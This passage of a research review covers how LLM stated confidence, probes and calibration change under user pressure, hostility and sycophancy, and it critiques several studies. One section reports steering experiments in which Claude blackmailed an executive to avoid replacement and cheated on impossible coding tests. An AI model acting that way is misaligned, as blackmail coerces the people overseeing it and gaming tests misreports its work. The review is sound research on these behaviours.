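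Tran concludes that the supplied answer matters and the user's stance doesn't. That holds for repairing mistakes but not for causing them, since the model lost 71 of the 119 correct answers after a bare "I think that's wrong". When the user supplied a wrong answer, the model lost 77 correct answers if the user only stated it, but 30 if the user also said that the model was mistaken. When the user contradicted the model and supplied the right answer, most of the apparent losses were scoring errors, caused by a program that matched answers too strictly.

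Tran's three internal signals were the length-normalized likelihood of the answer, P(True) and a linear probe. To build the probe, Tran averaged the final layer's activations over the words of each first answer and trained a logistic regression to predict whether that answer was correct. Tran then applied the probe to the second answer without retraining it, so any change in the score came from the activations and not from new weights. Using the same weights assumes that they still measure the same thing later in the conversation.

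The next table gives the average change from the first answer to the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agreement | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Contradiction and wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Contradiction and right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

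Stated confidence fell after all four messages, even when the user agreed with the model and when accuracy rose to 84.5%. The extra turn seems to have affected it more than anything the user said. Likelihood rose, perhaps because an answer that already appears in the conversation is easy to repeat.

Average P(True) changed only when the user pushed a wrong answer. Among the 30 correct answers that the model then gave up, average P(True) fell by 0.85. This fall was right because P(True) refers to the model's latest answer, which was now wrong. The model adopted the user's answer but, when asked whether it was true, gave "true" a low probability.

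The probe's score rose by 0.38 when the model kept a wrong answer after being asked to answer again, and by 0.64 when the user's correction led it to the right answer. The score fell by 0.35 when a user talked the model out of a correct answer. Tran concludes that on Qwen2.5-7B the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the correct one.

### Where the probe result failed

The probe's score rose on persistent mistakes in all 24 combinations of model and question set, but Tran tested the probe on its training questions. A probe with thousands of weights can memorize 200 questions, and this one perfectly separated the right first answers from the wrong ones. If it gives a wrong answer a score near zero, almost any change in the activations will raise that score.

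Tran later trained the probe on some of the questions and tested it on the rest. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score for persistent mistakes still rose by 0.32, whether the user asked again or agreed. On Llama-3-8B, it rose by 0.20 when the user asked again and by 0.12 when the user agreed. The corresponding rises on Qwen2-7B were 0.07 and 0.02, neither clearly different from zero. On Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell by 0.10 when the user asked again and rose by 0.12 when the user agreed. It fell on Mistral-7B and Phi-4.

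As a second check, Tran shuffled the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the training answers and retrained the probe 100 times. These probes can't learn correctness, so any large rise in their scores must come from something else. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, no shuffled probe matched the original probe's rise on held-out questions. On Mistral-7B, on Phi-4, and on Qwen2.5-14B when the user asked again, 29% to 59% of shuffled probes matched the original probe's rise on the training questions.

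The result for Qwen2.5-7B appears real, but Tran's explanation isn't the only possible one. On 67 persistent mistakes, the model gave exactly the same answer twice, yet the probe's score rose by 0.40. The probe was trained only on first answers, so it might simply give higher scores to second ones. The correct answers can't rule this out, because their scores on the training questions were near 1 and had little room to rise.

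In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, the score did not predict which wrong answers the model kept after the user supplied the right one. The AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.62 and never clearly different from chance. If the score measured how firmly a model holds on to an answer, it should also have predicted these mistakes.

Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 wrong answers when the user asked again. Asking once more corrected one of them, and asking in a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly twice. A user who keeps snapping "try again" is therefore unlikely to get a better answer from this model, even if its stated confidence falls each time.

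Most of these findings are exploratory. Before the experiment, Tran predicted that stated confidence would rise when a user pushed a wrong answer, but it fell. Tran also predicted that the probe would forecast the correctness of the second answer better than stated confidence, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The later tests of whether persistent mistakes could be repaired did follow plans Tran had fixed in advance.

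### The gap depends on the internal signal

Under pressure, Qwen2.5-7B can appear to become underconfident or overconfident, depending on which internal signal its stated confidence is compared with. After a user contradicted it with a wrong answer, its stated confidence fell by 0.17. This left stated confidence 0.19 lower relative to likelihood and 0.14 lower relative to the probe, but 0.09 higher relative to P(True), which itself fell by 0.26.

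After the other three messages, stated confidence fell relative to all three internal signals, but the drop ranged from 0.10 to 0.32. Comparing each signal with correct answers also gives mixed results. The next table covers 195 of the same questions, before and after the user pushed a wrong answer. The probe's results use only held-out questions.

| Signal | ECE: before / after | AUROC: before / after |
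|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.73 |
| Likelihood | 0.23 / 0.41 | 0.85 / 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 / 0.26 | 0.85 / 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.85 / 0.86 |

Before the contradiction, stated confidence was the worst of the four signals on both measures. Afterward, it ranked answers better than likelihood or the probe, and had a lower ECE than likelihood. A study could therefore report that pressure improved calibration if it recorded only stated confidence, but would report that pressure worsened it if it recorded only likelihood.

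The lower ECE for stated confidence after the contradiction is misleading, however. Average stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10 while accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44, so the model was underconfident by about 0.3 on average both before and after. Before the contradiction, the ECE was well above 0.3, which means that the model was overconfident on some groups of answers and very underconfident on others. Afterward, nearly all the error was underconfidence.

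Only P(True) held up on both measures, but Tran calculated this table for just one model, one question set and one type of message. The fall in stated confidence was also specific to Qwen2.5-7B, where it appeared on all six question sets. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages. When the user asked four other models to answer again, P(True) also changed little, and likelihood rose in all but Mistral-7B.

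This also limits what we can conclude from the weaker correlation that Zhang and colleagues found after criticism. They compared stated confidence only with token probability, and the result might have been different with P(True) or a probe.

### Probes trained on calm text

Researchers usually train probes on ordinary questions. If such a probe's score falls after a user insults the model, the model may have become less certain, or the probe may be inaccurate on activations unlike those it was trained on.

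Activations respond to pressure. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), activations predicted how strongly a model favored the user's wrong suggestion over the right answer, explaining 48% of the variation in the smallest model and 74% in the best case. A changed probe score could therefore reflect a real change in the model.

Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, compared the activations of a tiny model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, after eight kinds of follow-up on impossible coding tasks. Shaming the model for an earlier failure moved its average activations 24.3 units from those after a calm message, and threatening to cancel the project moved them 27.8. Encouragement moved them 24.6 and curiosity 34.8, so the shift isn't specific to hostility. Usman took the activations from the end of each reply, so they also reflect differences in what the model wrote. The experiment didn't measure confidence.

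Evidence on how well probes work on new wording is mixed, though the short survey of earlier work in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) is mostly discouraging. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues added typos to true and false statements, scrambled their word order or translated them. In Llama 3.1 8B, two kinds of probe and P(True) all separated the original true and false statements almost perfectly, but did worse as the text became less like ordinary writing. The researchers retrained the probes on the altered text, so the activations must have separated truth from falsehood less clearly.

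An insult before a question doesn't change the question, so it may do less damage than a typo in it. Rewording doesn't always do damage either. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on original answers reached an AUROC of 0.93 on paraphrased answers to new questions.

Probes may be less reliable under user pressure than under paraphrasing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of several kinds of factual statement worked well on the other kinds, but failed to detect false answers given to please a user. Training on all the kinds of example together fixed the problem, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect these answers.

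Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains how a probe can go wrong in this way. In the experiment, a model receives a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one. In a Gemma model that always lied to rivals, such a probe ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backward, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

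Calm questions create a similar ambiguity, because the answers a model gets right are often the ones it would keep if a user objected. A probe trained on calm questions could learn to predict either whether an answer is correct or whether the model would keep it, and the difference would appear only when a user objects. That would fit Tran's result on Qwen2.5-7B.

Retraining the probe for each tone isn't a complete solution. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts and retrained a probe for each. On rival conversations, the retrained probes' AUROC ranged from 0.08 to 1.00, while a single frozen probe scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on the same prompts. The retrained scores alone could suggest that some prompts had changed how the model represented the truth. But on a different task, a frozen probe scored 0.28 where a retrained one reached 1.00. Jayabahu recommends reporting both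 frozen and retrained scores.

### A test with hostile and neutral versions

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a correctness probe trained on calm prompts still works on prompts containing insults or threats. Such an experiment would need a few thousand questions with known answers, each with a neutral, a hostile and an irrelevant opening. All versions of a question would have to be in the same set, either training or test, so that the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing the question.

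The researchers would train one probe on the neutral versions, freeze it and test it on all three versions of the held-out questions. They would train a second probe on hostile versions and test it on insults absent from its training data. They would also retrain both probes many times with shuffled labels. If the shuffled probes' scores changed as much between tones as the real probes' scores, the change would have nothing to do with correctness.

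| Calm probe on hostile text | Hostile-trained probe on hostile text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks answers well, scores match accuracy | Ranks answers well | The calm probe is safe to use |
| Ranks answers well, scores too high or too low | Ranks answers well | The calm probe needs a new scale |
| Ranks answers poorly | Ranks answers well | The information is there, but the calm probe misses it |
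| Ranks answers poorly | Ranks answers poorly | Hostility weakened the signal, or the training set was too small |

Questions that receive the same answer in both tones would be especially useful because accuracy on them can't differ between tones. Any change in the probe's average score would therefore come from the wording around the question. If stated confidence stayed the same on these questions while the probe's score fell by 0.10, the gap between the two would grow by 0.10 with no change in accuracy.

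Miao and Ungar's reversal suggests that activations are sensitive to what the model is asked to do, which is one more reason to keep the request for a confidence score identical in every version of the prompt.

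## Why hostile wording could change stated confidence

Nobody has yet shown that an insult changes a model's stated confidence more than an irrelevant sentence does, so any effect of hostility may turn out to be small. If there is an effect, one reason may be that training on human preferences taught models to placate unhappy users. A hostile message may also imply an instruction about style, or the model may reply as a character spoken to that way would. Hostile text may also activate internal representations of emotion that alter the reply.

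### Training that rewards agreement and assurance

Developers train chat models partly on human judgments of which reply is better. If raters favor replies that agree with them and sound sure, the model learns to do both. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites earlier work that traced part of sycophancy to such preference data. An insult usually signals that the user is dissatisfied, and a model that has learned this behavior might respond by apologizing, giving way or sounding firmer.

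*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding agreement damages calibration. The experiment compared three versions of Qwen3-8B: the original, one trained on correct trivia answers, and one trained by reinforcement learning to agree with users who suggest wrong answers. During the third version's training, a reply earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing, and earned 0.2 for doing neither. Words such as "certainly" and "definitely" earned up to half a point more. All three versions then answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with no user opinion in the prompt.

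| Version | ECE (95% interval) | Largest gap in any confidence group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 0.199 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 0.213 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 0.223 | 54.9% |

Despite the paper's title, this is a null result. The ECE rose by 0.006, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 38% of the time. Sahoo roughly estimates that detecting such a small rise would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. Sahoo also argues that the training left lasting damage, because after a statistical correction the model trained to agree had a higher ECE than the one trained on correct answers (0.042 against 0.037). But the original model's ECE after the same correction was 0.060, the highest of the three.

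The training may also have been too weak to test the idea. Qwen3-8B resisted wrong suggestions from the start, correcting the user in two of three sample conversations. Sahoo takes a small rise in the training loss as evidence that training changed the model, but that rise doesn't show that the model agreed with more wrong answers. The scoring rule also searched for particular words, so a reply that mentioned the wrong answer and rejected it could still earn the full point if it avoided words such as "wrong" and "actually".

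Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities of the option letters, but the bonus for "certainly" would be more likely to affect what the model says. The experiment therefore does not show whether such training inflates stated confidence. It also included no hostile users.

If preference training is responsible, an insult should have a larger effect on a model after that training than before it. Zhang and colleagues tested base models, which have not had preference training, and found that criticism raised stated confidence no more than irrelevant text did. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the effect is larger after training.

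### An implied instruction about style

Hostile messages often include instructions about how to answer. "Stop waffling, you idiot", for example, is a request for a direct reply, and a model that follows instructions will give one. Even an insult with no instruction might suggest that the user is impatient and wants a short answer. The best evidence that models treat such wording as a matter of style is that they hedge less after a civil demand for a straight answer.

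Balani and Panda looked at both style and substance. They gave a model summaries of statistical results and worded the request for an interpretation in different ways. One request asked for a balanced description, one for a "completely honest" assessment that softened nothing, and one for criticism "as brutally critical as possible". They collected 30 responses for each combination of request and data. A second model, given the correct interpretation, judged whether each conclusion was wrong.

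The table gives the average number of hedging words per response, then the share of responses with a wrong conclusion. In the confounded data, an apparent effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for response length.

| Data | Balanced | Completely honest | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 4.6 / 0% | 3.1 / 0% | 9.6 / 97% |
| Confounded effect | 4.6 / 0% | 1.2 / 0% | 5.1 / 0% |
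| No effect, large sample | 3.8 / 0% | 1.4 / 0% | 7.3 / 7% |
| No clear effect, small sample | 6.8 / 3% | 1.6 / 13% | 5.4 / 70% |

The request for honesty cut hedging by a third to three quarters. Conclusions stayed correct for three of the four kinds of data, and for the fourth, wrong conclusions rose only from one to four out of 30. This is what we would expect from style-following, though the experiment didn't measure numerical confidence or internal signals.

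The request for brutal criticism had a different effect. When the data were confounded and criticism was warranted, it changed the tone of 83% of responses without making any conclusion wrong. When the effect was real, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on it. The instruction to focus only on weaknesses applied to content as well as style, much like a user's demand to "stop making excuses and admit it's wrong."

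The tone labels are less reliable than the word counts. The judge was supposed to label a change "tone only" if the conclusion stayed essentially the same. Yet it gave that label to all 30 brutally critical responses about the real effect, including the 29 whose conclusions it had marked as wrong.

None of these requests insulted the model. If style-following explains the effect of hostile messages, a polite request for a direct answer should reduce hedging as much as a rude one, and an insult that implies no request should not change it. Internal confidence and accuracy should stay the same. Whether hedging rises or falls should depend on the request, since the demand for honesty reduced hedging while the demand for criticism usually increased it.

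### Answering as the addressed character would

Before developers turn a language model into an assistant, it learns to predict text that people wrote. In that text, experts tend to sound sure of themselves, and people who have just been called stupid may apologize, lose confidence or become defensive. When a user calls the model useless, it might express as much confidence as an insulted person would.

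*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* provides the best evidence that an assigned character can change stated confidence without changing accuracy. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o science questions ranging from high school to doctoral level. In one prompt, the model estimated how many of ten questions it could answer correctly. In a separate prompt, it answered them. The researchers repeated this with the model in the role of an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person, and computed

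$$\text{overplacement}=(\text{confidence}_{\text{role}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{role}})-(\text{confidence}_{\text{self}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{self}})$$

Suppose a model answering as itself predicts that it will get seven of ten questions right and gets six, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Answering as an expert, it predicts nine and still gets six, so its overplacement is 30 − 10 = 20 points. Answering as a layperson, it predicts four and gets six, so its overplacement is −20 − 10 = −30 points. When accuracy doesn't change, overplacement equals the change in confidence.

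All three models had positive scores when answering as experts and negative scores when answering as laypeople, while accuracy stayed about the same. When answering as a randomly chosen person, Llama and GPT-4o had negative scores, and Claude's was close to zero. The results for race, gender and age are less clear. GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied with these traits, and the paper is inconsistent about whether an Asian persona made models more or less confident.

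A model playing a layperson convincingly would also get more questions wrong. The models took on the role when they estimated their scores but not when they answered, which suggests that the role changed their stated confidence and not how they worked on the questions. However, they made these estimates for a set of questions without writing any answers, and the role might have less effect on confidence in a particular answer.

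Telling a model to act as a layperson is also an instruction, so style-following explains the result almost as well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use the same insult on different characters. One system prompt would introduce the assistant as a nervous first-year student, and another as a celebrated physicist. If the character matters, "You know nothing about physics" should lower the student's confidence more than the physicist's, compared with each character's confidence without the insult.

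If hostile wording changes stated confidence because models imitate characters, the change should also appear in base models, unlike an effect of preference training, because models learn to imitate characters before that training. Zhang and colleagues' results from base models give this explanation little support.

### Internal representations of emotion

A model can better predict what people write if it keeps track of their emotions, because an angry customer and a satisfied one write different things. Hostile wording might activate the model's representations of anger, fear or guilt, which could change how it replies, whether or not the model feels anything.

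Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. They then recorded the model's activations about two-thirds of the way through the network and averaged them over each story from the 50th token onward.

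With $\bar h_e$ as the average for all stories about emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}$$

Subtracting the overall average removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user happily said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers. In another test, a user said their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. The later layers still differed between the versions while the model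 read about the party, especially just before the reply. An insult could similarly affect how a model processes a neutral question that follows it.

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model nine antagonistic prompts. One called it completely useless, and another threatened to have it shut down permanently unless it gave the user exactly what they wanted. The model typically replied calmly, and the ordinary anger vector did not activate during its replies, but an "anger deflection" vector did. The researchers had derived this vector from dialogues where a speaker feels one emotion and shows another, and it seems to represent anger that the situation implies but the speaker doesn't express. Its activation isn't a reliable sign of abuse, since vectors of this kind also responded to some strongly positive prompts.

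The model represents the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker separately. The vector for "the other speaker is angry" was most similar to the vectors for the current speaker being "sorry" (cosine 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). Adding the angry-speaker vector to the activations after the greeting "Hi, Claude" made the model apologize. This suggests how an angry user might make a model less confident. However, Claude wrote the dialogues used to derive these vectors, so the vectors may reflect Claude's assumptions about how people respond to anger.

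A vector for the model's own hostility is therefore a poor guide to how it responds to hostile users. For example, *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) identified a hostility vector in simulated encounters, but derived it from responses in which the model itself had to be hostile.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with emotion vectors to test whether the vectors affect its behavior. In the blackmail scenario, an AI assistant at a company learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the coding task, the tests require an impossibly fast program, but the model can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. The table shows how often the model misbehaved when they added or subtracted a vector 5% as large as the typical activation.

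| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail tests used an earlier version of the model because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly toward it. In the example the paper describes in detail, steering toward "desperate" led the model to cheat, but its text showed no sign of desperation. Emotion vectors could therefore influence a reply to an insult even if the reply reads as calm.

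Steering the model toward the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made it more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering toward "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy. A hostile user might therefore make the model give way or become more insistent, depending on which vectors the user's wording activates.

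Sofroniew and colleagues measured preferences and behavior, not confidence or calibration, so the link to stated confidence is only a hypothesis. Two of their observations make the link more plausible. When they steered the model away from "nervous", it blackmailed more often, and its reasoning sounded confident and showed few moral doubts. The model also ranked openly admitting uncertainty first among 64 activities that it compared in pairs. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read descriptions of activities made those activities less attractive to it, but the researchers didn't test whether it then admitted uncertainty less often.

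The steering also doesn't show that ordinary insults activate these vectors strongly enough to change stated confidence. If they do, the activation just before the reply should predict the size of the change. That is a good place to measure because emotion activations there correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. Suppressing the relevant vector should also remove the effect, even with the insult still in the prompt.

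### Emotional and logical assertiveness

An emotional reply might sound more forceful without offering different evidence. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) found some evidence that a model represents emotional and logical assertiveness separately. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to predict human ratings of assertiveness for 645 texts, including news comments and online arguments, then examined its activations for the 25 most assertive texts.

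The texts formed two clusters on a two-dimensional map of these activations. Using summaries by ChatGPT, the researchers labeled one cluster "emotional" and the other "logical", meaning that its texts relied on facts and statistics. Removing the emotional component from the activations made the model's predictions worse for most kinds of text, while removing the logical component mainly affected the logical texts.

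Tsujimura and Tagade describe the components as orthogonal, but a map of this kind doesn't preserve angles, and 25 texts is a very small sample. The model was also rating other people's writing, so the result is not direct evidence about its confidence in its own answers. The result still gives researchers a reason to score a reply's forcefulness separately from the facts it cites. If hostility works through emotion, it might make replies more or less forceful without changing those facts.

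### Comparing the predictions

The explanations can overlap. For example, preference training could be an origin of the effect and emotion vectors a mechanism. Sofroniew and colleagues think the vectors are part of the machinery models use to portray characters, which would make them part of the character-based explanation. They found that training Claude as an assistant left the pattern of emotion activations largely intact, but made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "exuberant" less active.

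| Explanation | Accuracy and internal confidence | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Could change or stay the same | The effect appears or grows after preference training |
| Implied style instruction | Stay the same | A polite version of the instruction works equally well |
| Addressed character | Accuracy stays about the same | The effect depends on which character the user insults |
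| Emotion representations | Could change or stay the same | Suppressing the vector removes the effect |

The second column separates a change in how the model reports its confidence from a change in how it works out the answer. Suppose "Give me a straight answer, idiot" cuts the share of replies with hedges from 40% to 10%. If accuracy stays at 80% and P(True) at 0.82, the model has probably changed only its style. But if accuracy falls to 74% and P(True) to 0.75, the message has also affected how the model works out the answer.

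The evidence from commands and personas mostly points to a change in how models report confidence. This is possible because models represent accuracy and stated confidence along largely separate internal directions, as Miao and Ungar found. But none of the experiments behind these explanations compared hostile and neutral wording while measuring all three of stated confidence, accuracy and an internal signal.

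Dobariya and Kumar suggest that hostile wording can also change how a model reasons. They speculate that GPT-5-nano treats threats as possible attempts to get around its safety rules, and uses some of its reasoning on policy checks instead of the question. This might explain why its accuracy fell by 11 points in their first experiment. But they also suggest that a threat can make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason harder, so their account could explain either a loss or a gain in accuracy. A better test would be to compare the length and content of each model's reasoning with and without the threat.

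A change in style can look like a change in internal confidence, because token probabilities depend on what the model has already written. Researchers can avoid this by reading the activations before the reply begins, or by measuring P(True) for the same fixed answer in every condition.

Experiments also need to test the insult separately from the instruction to answer directly. Each question would be asked with neither, with the insult alone, with a polite version of the instruction alone, and with both. If style-following is the explanation, the instruction should reduce hedging by the same amount with or without the insult. An effect of the insult alone would suggest one of the other explanations, unless the model treats the insult as a request for brevity.

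To test the emotion hypothesis, researchers need to predict in advance whether confidence will rise or fall. Otherwise they could attribute a fall to guilt and a rise to anger, and no result would count against the hypothesis. They could add the "guilty" vector to an open-weight model as it answers neutral questions, then record its stated confidence, accuracy and abstention. Kumaran and colleagues changed abstention in Gemma with vectors between 1.5% and 6% of the size of its activations, similar to the 5% that changed Claude's behavior. Researchers could also add random vectors of the same size to check whether any disturbance that large has the same effect.

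## Methods for keeping confidence calibrated under pressure

Prompt instructions tried so far have done little for calibration, though they would be the easiest remedy to apply. Zhang and colleagues found that telling models to report their softmax probabilities made no significant difference. Basta and colleagues found that telling models to revise their answers only in response to evidence mostly made them less willing to concede. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) reports that a similar instruction helped when the other side only gave a different answer, but helped less when it also gave an argument.

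Other researchers have trained a separate probe to score each answer, or trained the model itself to state better-calibrated confidence. Only one of the methods below was tested with an insult, and its results don't separate the insult from the other test messages.

### Calibration at each turn

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested criticism and praise, extended expected calibration error (ECE) to conversations in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. Their measure, ECE@T, is the ECE of the answers at turn $T$ alone. Pooling the turns can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model is always 70% confident, but is right 80% of the time at turn 1 and 60% at turn 2, after an objection. If both turns have the same number of answers, the pooled ECE is zero, but ECE@1 and ECE@2 are both 0.10.

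The researchers tested three small open-weight models on trivia (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and search queries (Natural Questions). After each answer, the user sent one of eight messages at random, until the model changed its answer or the conversation reached five turns. The messages included "Are you certain about that?", a claim that most people would disagree, and a suggested alternative answer. One was an insult ("That is a stupid response! Think before you answer."), but none was a threat or a demand to stop hedging.

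The table shows ECE@1 and ECE@2 for stated confidence, for the length-normalized likelihood of the answer, and for MTCal, the probe the researchers trained as a remedy.

| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Likelihood | MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.06 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.07 → 0.22 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.24 → 0.35 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
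| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.08 → 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SciQ | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 0.34 → 0.46 | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SciQ | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.02 |

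After one objection, stated confidence was worse calibrated in eight of the nine rows, and likelihood was worse calibrated in all nine. In Llama, likelihood became more overconfident. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where likelihood rose, the answer changed from right to wrong.

These results pool all eight messages, so we can't tell whether the insult did more harm than "Are you certain about that?" There was also no neutral second message for comparison. Tran found that likelihood rises even when a user just asks again, so the extra turn may explain part of the harm.

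### Scoring the answer without the conversation

Most of the increase in likelihood's calibration error disappeared when Zhang, Li and colleagues scored each later answer as a reply to the original question alone, without the turns in between. Llama's ECE rose only from 0.076 at the first turn to 0.081 at the second, Qwen's from 0.236 to 0.247, and Gemma's from 0.092 to 0.103. The researchers use this method as a baseline for MTCal, which outperforms it at the second turn, though only narrowly for Gemma.

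The baseline is still attractive for hostile messages because an insult can't distort a score computed without it. The insult may still change the answer, but the score then applies to the new answer. However, leaving out the conversation also leaves out any good evidence the user gave, and it doesn't fix calibration that was poor from the start, as Qwen's figures show. The researchers tested the baseline using likelihood, not by asking the model to state its confidence in a fresh chat.

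### How MTCal learns its scores

MTCal leaves the language model unchanged. It averages the final layer's activations over the tokens and passes the result to a small two-layer network, which outputs a confidence score. For each question set, the researchers used 800 questions for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

The network can't be trained to minimize expected calibration error (ECE) directly, because sorting answers into groups makes ECE jump instead of changing smoothly. Training on labels of 0 and 1 would tend to push the scores toward the extremes. The method instead groups the training answers at each turn by likelihood and gives each answer its group's accuracy as a target. The network minimizes the squared difference between its score and that target. If second-turn answers with a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9 are right 55% of the time, each gets a target of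 0.55, whether it is right or wrong. First-turn answers in the same range might get a target of 0.85.

Keeping the turns separate was important. On Llama's trivia answers, the ECE of a version trained on groups pooled across turns rose from 0.07 to 0.21, while MTCal's fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

MTCal may be much better at matching average confidence to accuracy than at identifying wrong answers, since right and wrong answers in a group share a target. The researchers don't report AUROC, but Llama's Brier scores with MTCal were between 0.20 and 0.23, not far below the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would give. For Gemma on SciQ, stated confidence had a higher ECE than MTCal but a better Brier score (0.107 against 0.122). The comparisons don't appear to include the simplest alternative, rescaling likelihood separately for each turn, which could meet MTCal's targets without using the activations.

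### From persuasion to abuse

A version of MTCal trained only on trivia worked nearly as well on the other two question sets. But the training and test conversations used the same eight messages, so this result doesn't show whether the method transfers to new kinds of pressure.

Calibrators probably transfer less well to new kinds of pressure. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to detect replies that gave in to a user's wrong suggestion, and it still worked on new questions and close paraphrases. Under different forms of influence, it still ranked replies better than chance, but classifying them with the original threshold was no better than guessing. A calibrator that failed in this way would keep some of its AUROC but lose its calibration. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes another risk for fixed probes. Information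 that a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can look non-factual by the end, and vice versa.

Suppose user objections in the training conversations cut accuracy from 80% to 50%, and the probe learns to report about 50% whenever the user is displeased. If a threat doesn't change the model's answers, accuracy stays at 80% and the probe is underconfident by about 30 points. If the threat makes the model yield to the user more often and accuracy falls to 30%, the probe is overconfident by about 20 points.

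Zhang, Li and colleagues print one conversation that contains the insult. Asked for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, the model correctly answered Henry IV, and MTCal gave this a confidence of 0.65. The score rose to 0.69 after a civil objection and to 0.75 after the insult, then fell to 0.44 when the model switched to a wrong answer. So the insult doesn't always lower the score, but the researchers attribute the rise to the model having given the same answer three times by then.

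### Choosing words with ConfChat

ConfChat uses MTCal's score while the model is writing. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens, feeds each one back to the model, and asks MTCal for a confidence. It then combines the token's probability $p$ with that confidence $c$:

$$s=0.4\,p+0.6\,c$$

At the first turn, ConfChat picks the token with the highest $s$. At later turns, it scores candidate tokens twice, once from the first-turn prompt and once from the current conversation, and adds the two scores for any token that appears in both candidate lists.

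Say a model first answers Canberra, and the user then pushes for Sydney. In the current conversation, Sydney scores 0.56 and Canberra 0.48, so Sydney would win on those scores alone. From the first-turn prompt, Canberra scores 0.76 and Sydney 0.26. Adding the two sets of scores gives Canberra 1.24 and Sydney 0.82, so the model keeps its answer.

ConfChat raised accuracy by an average of 1.3% at the first turn and kept it fairly stable as the objections continued. On Llama, it did better than either a warning about misleading users or giving the model the likelihood of its earlier answers. It is slow because it checks five candidates for every token, and like MTCal, it needs access to the model's activations.

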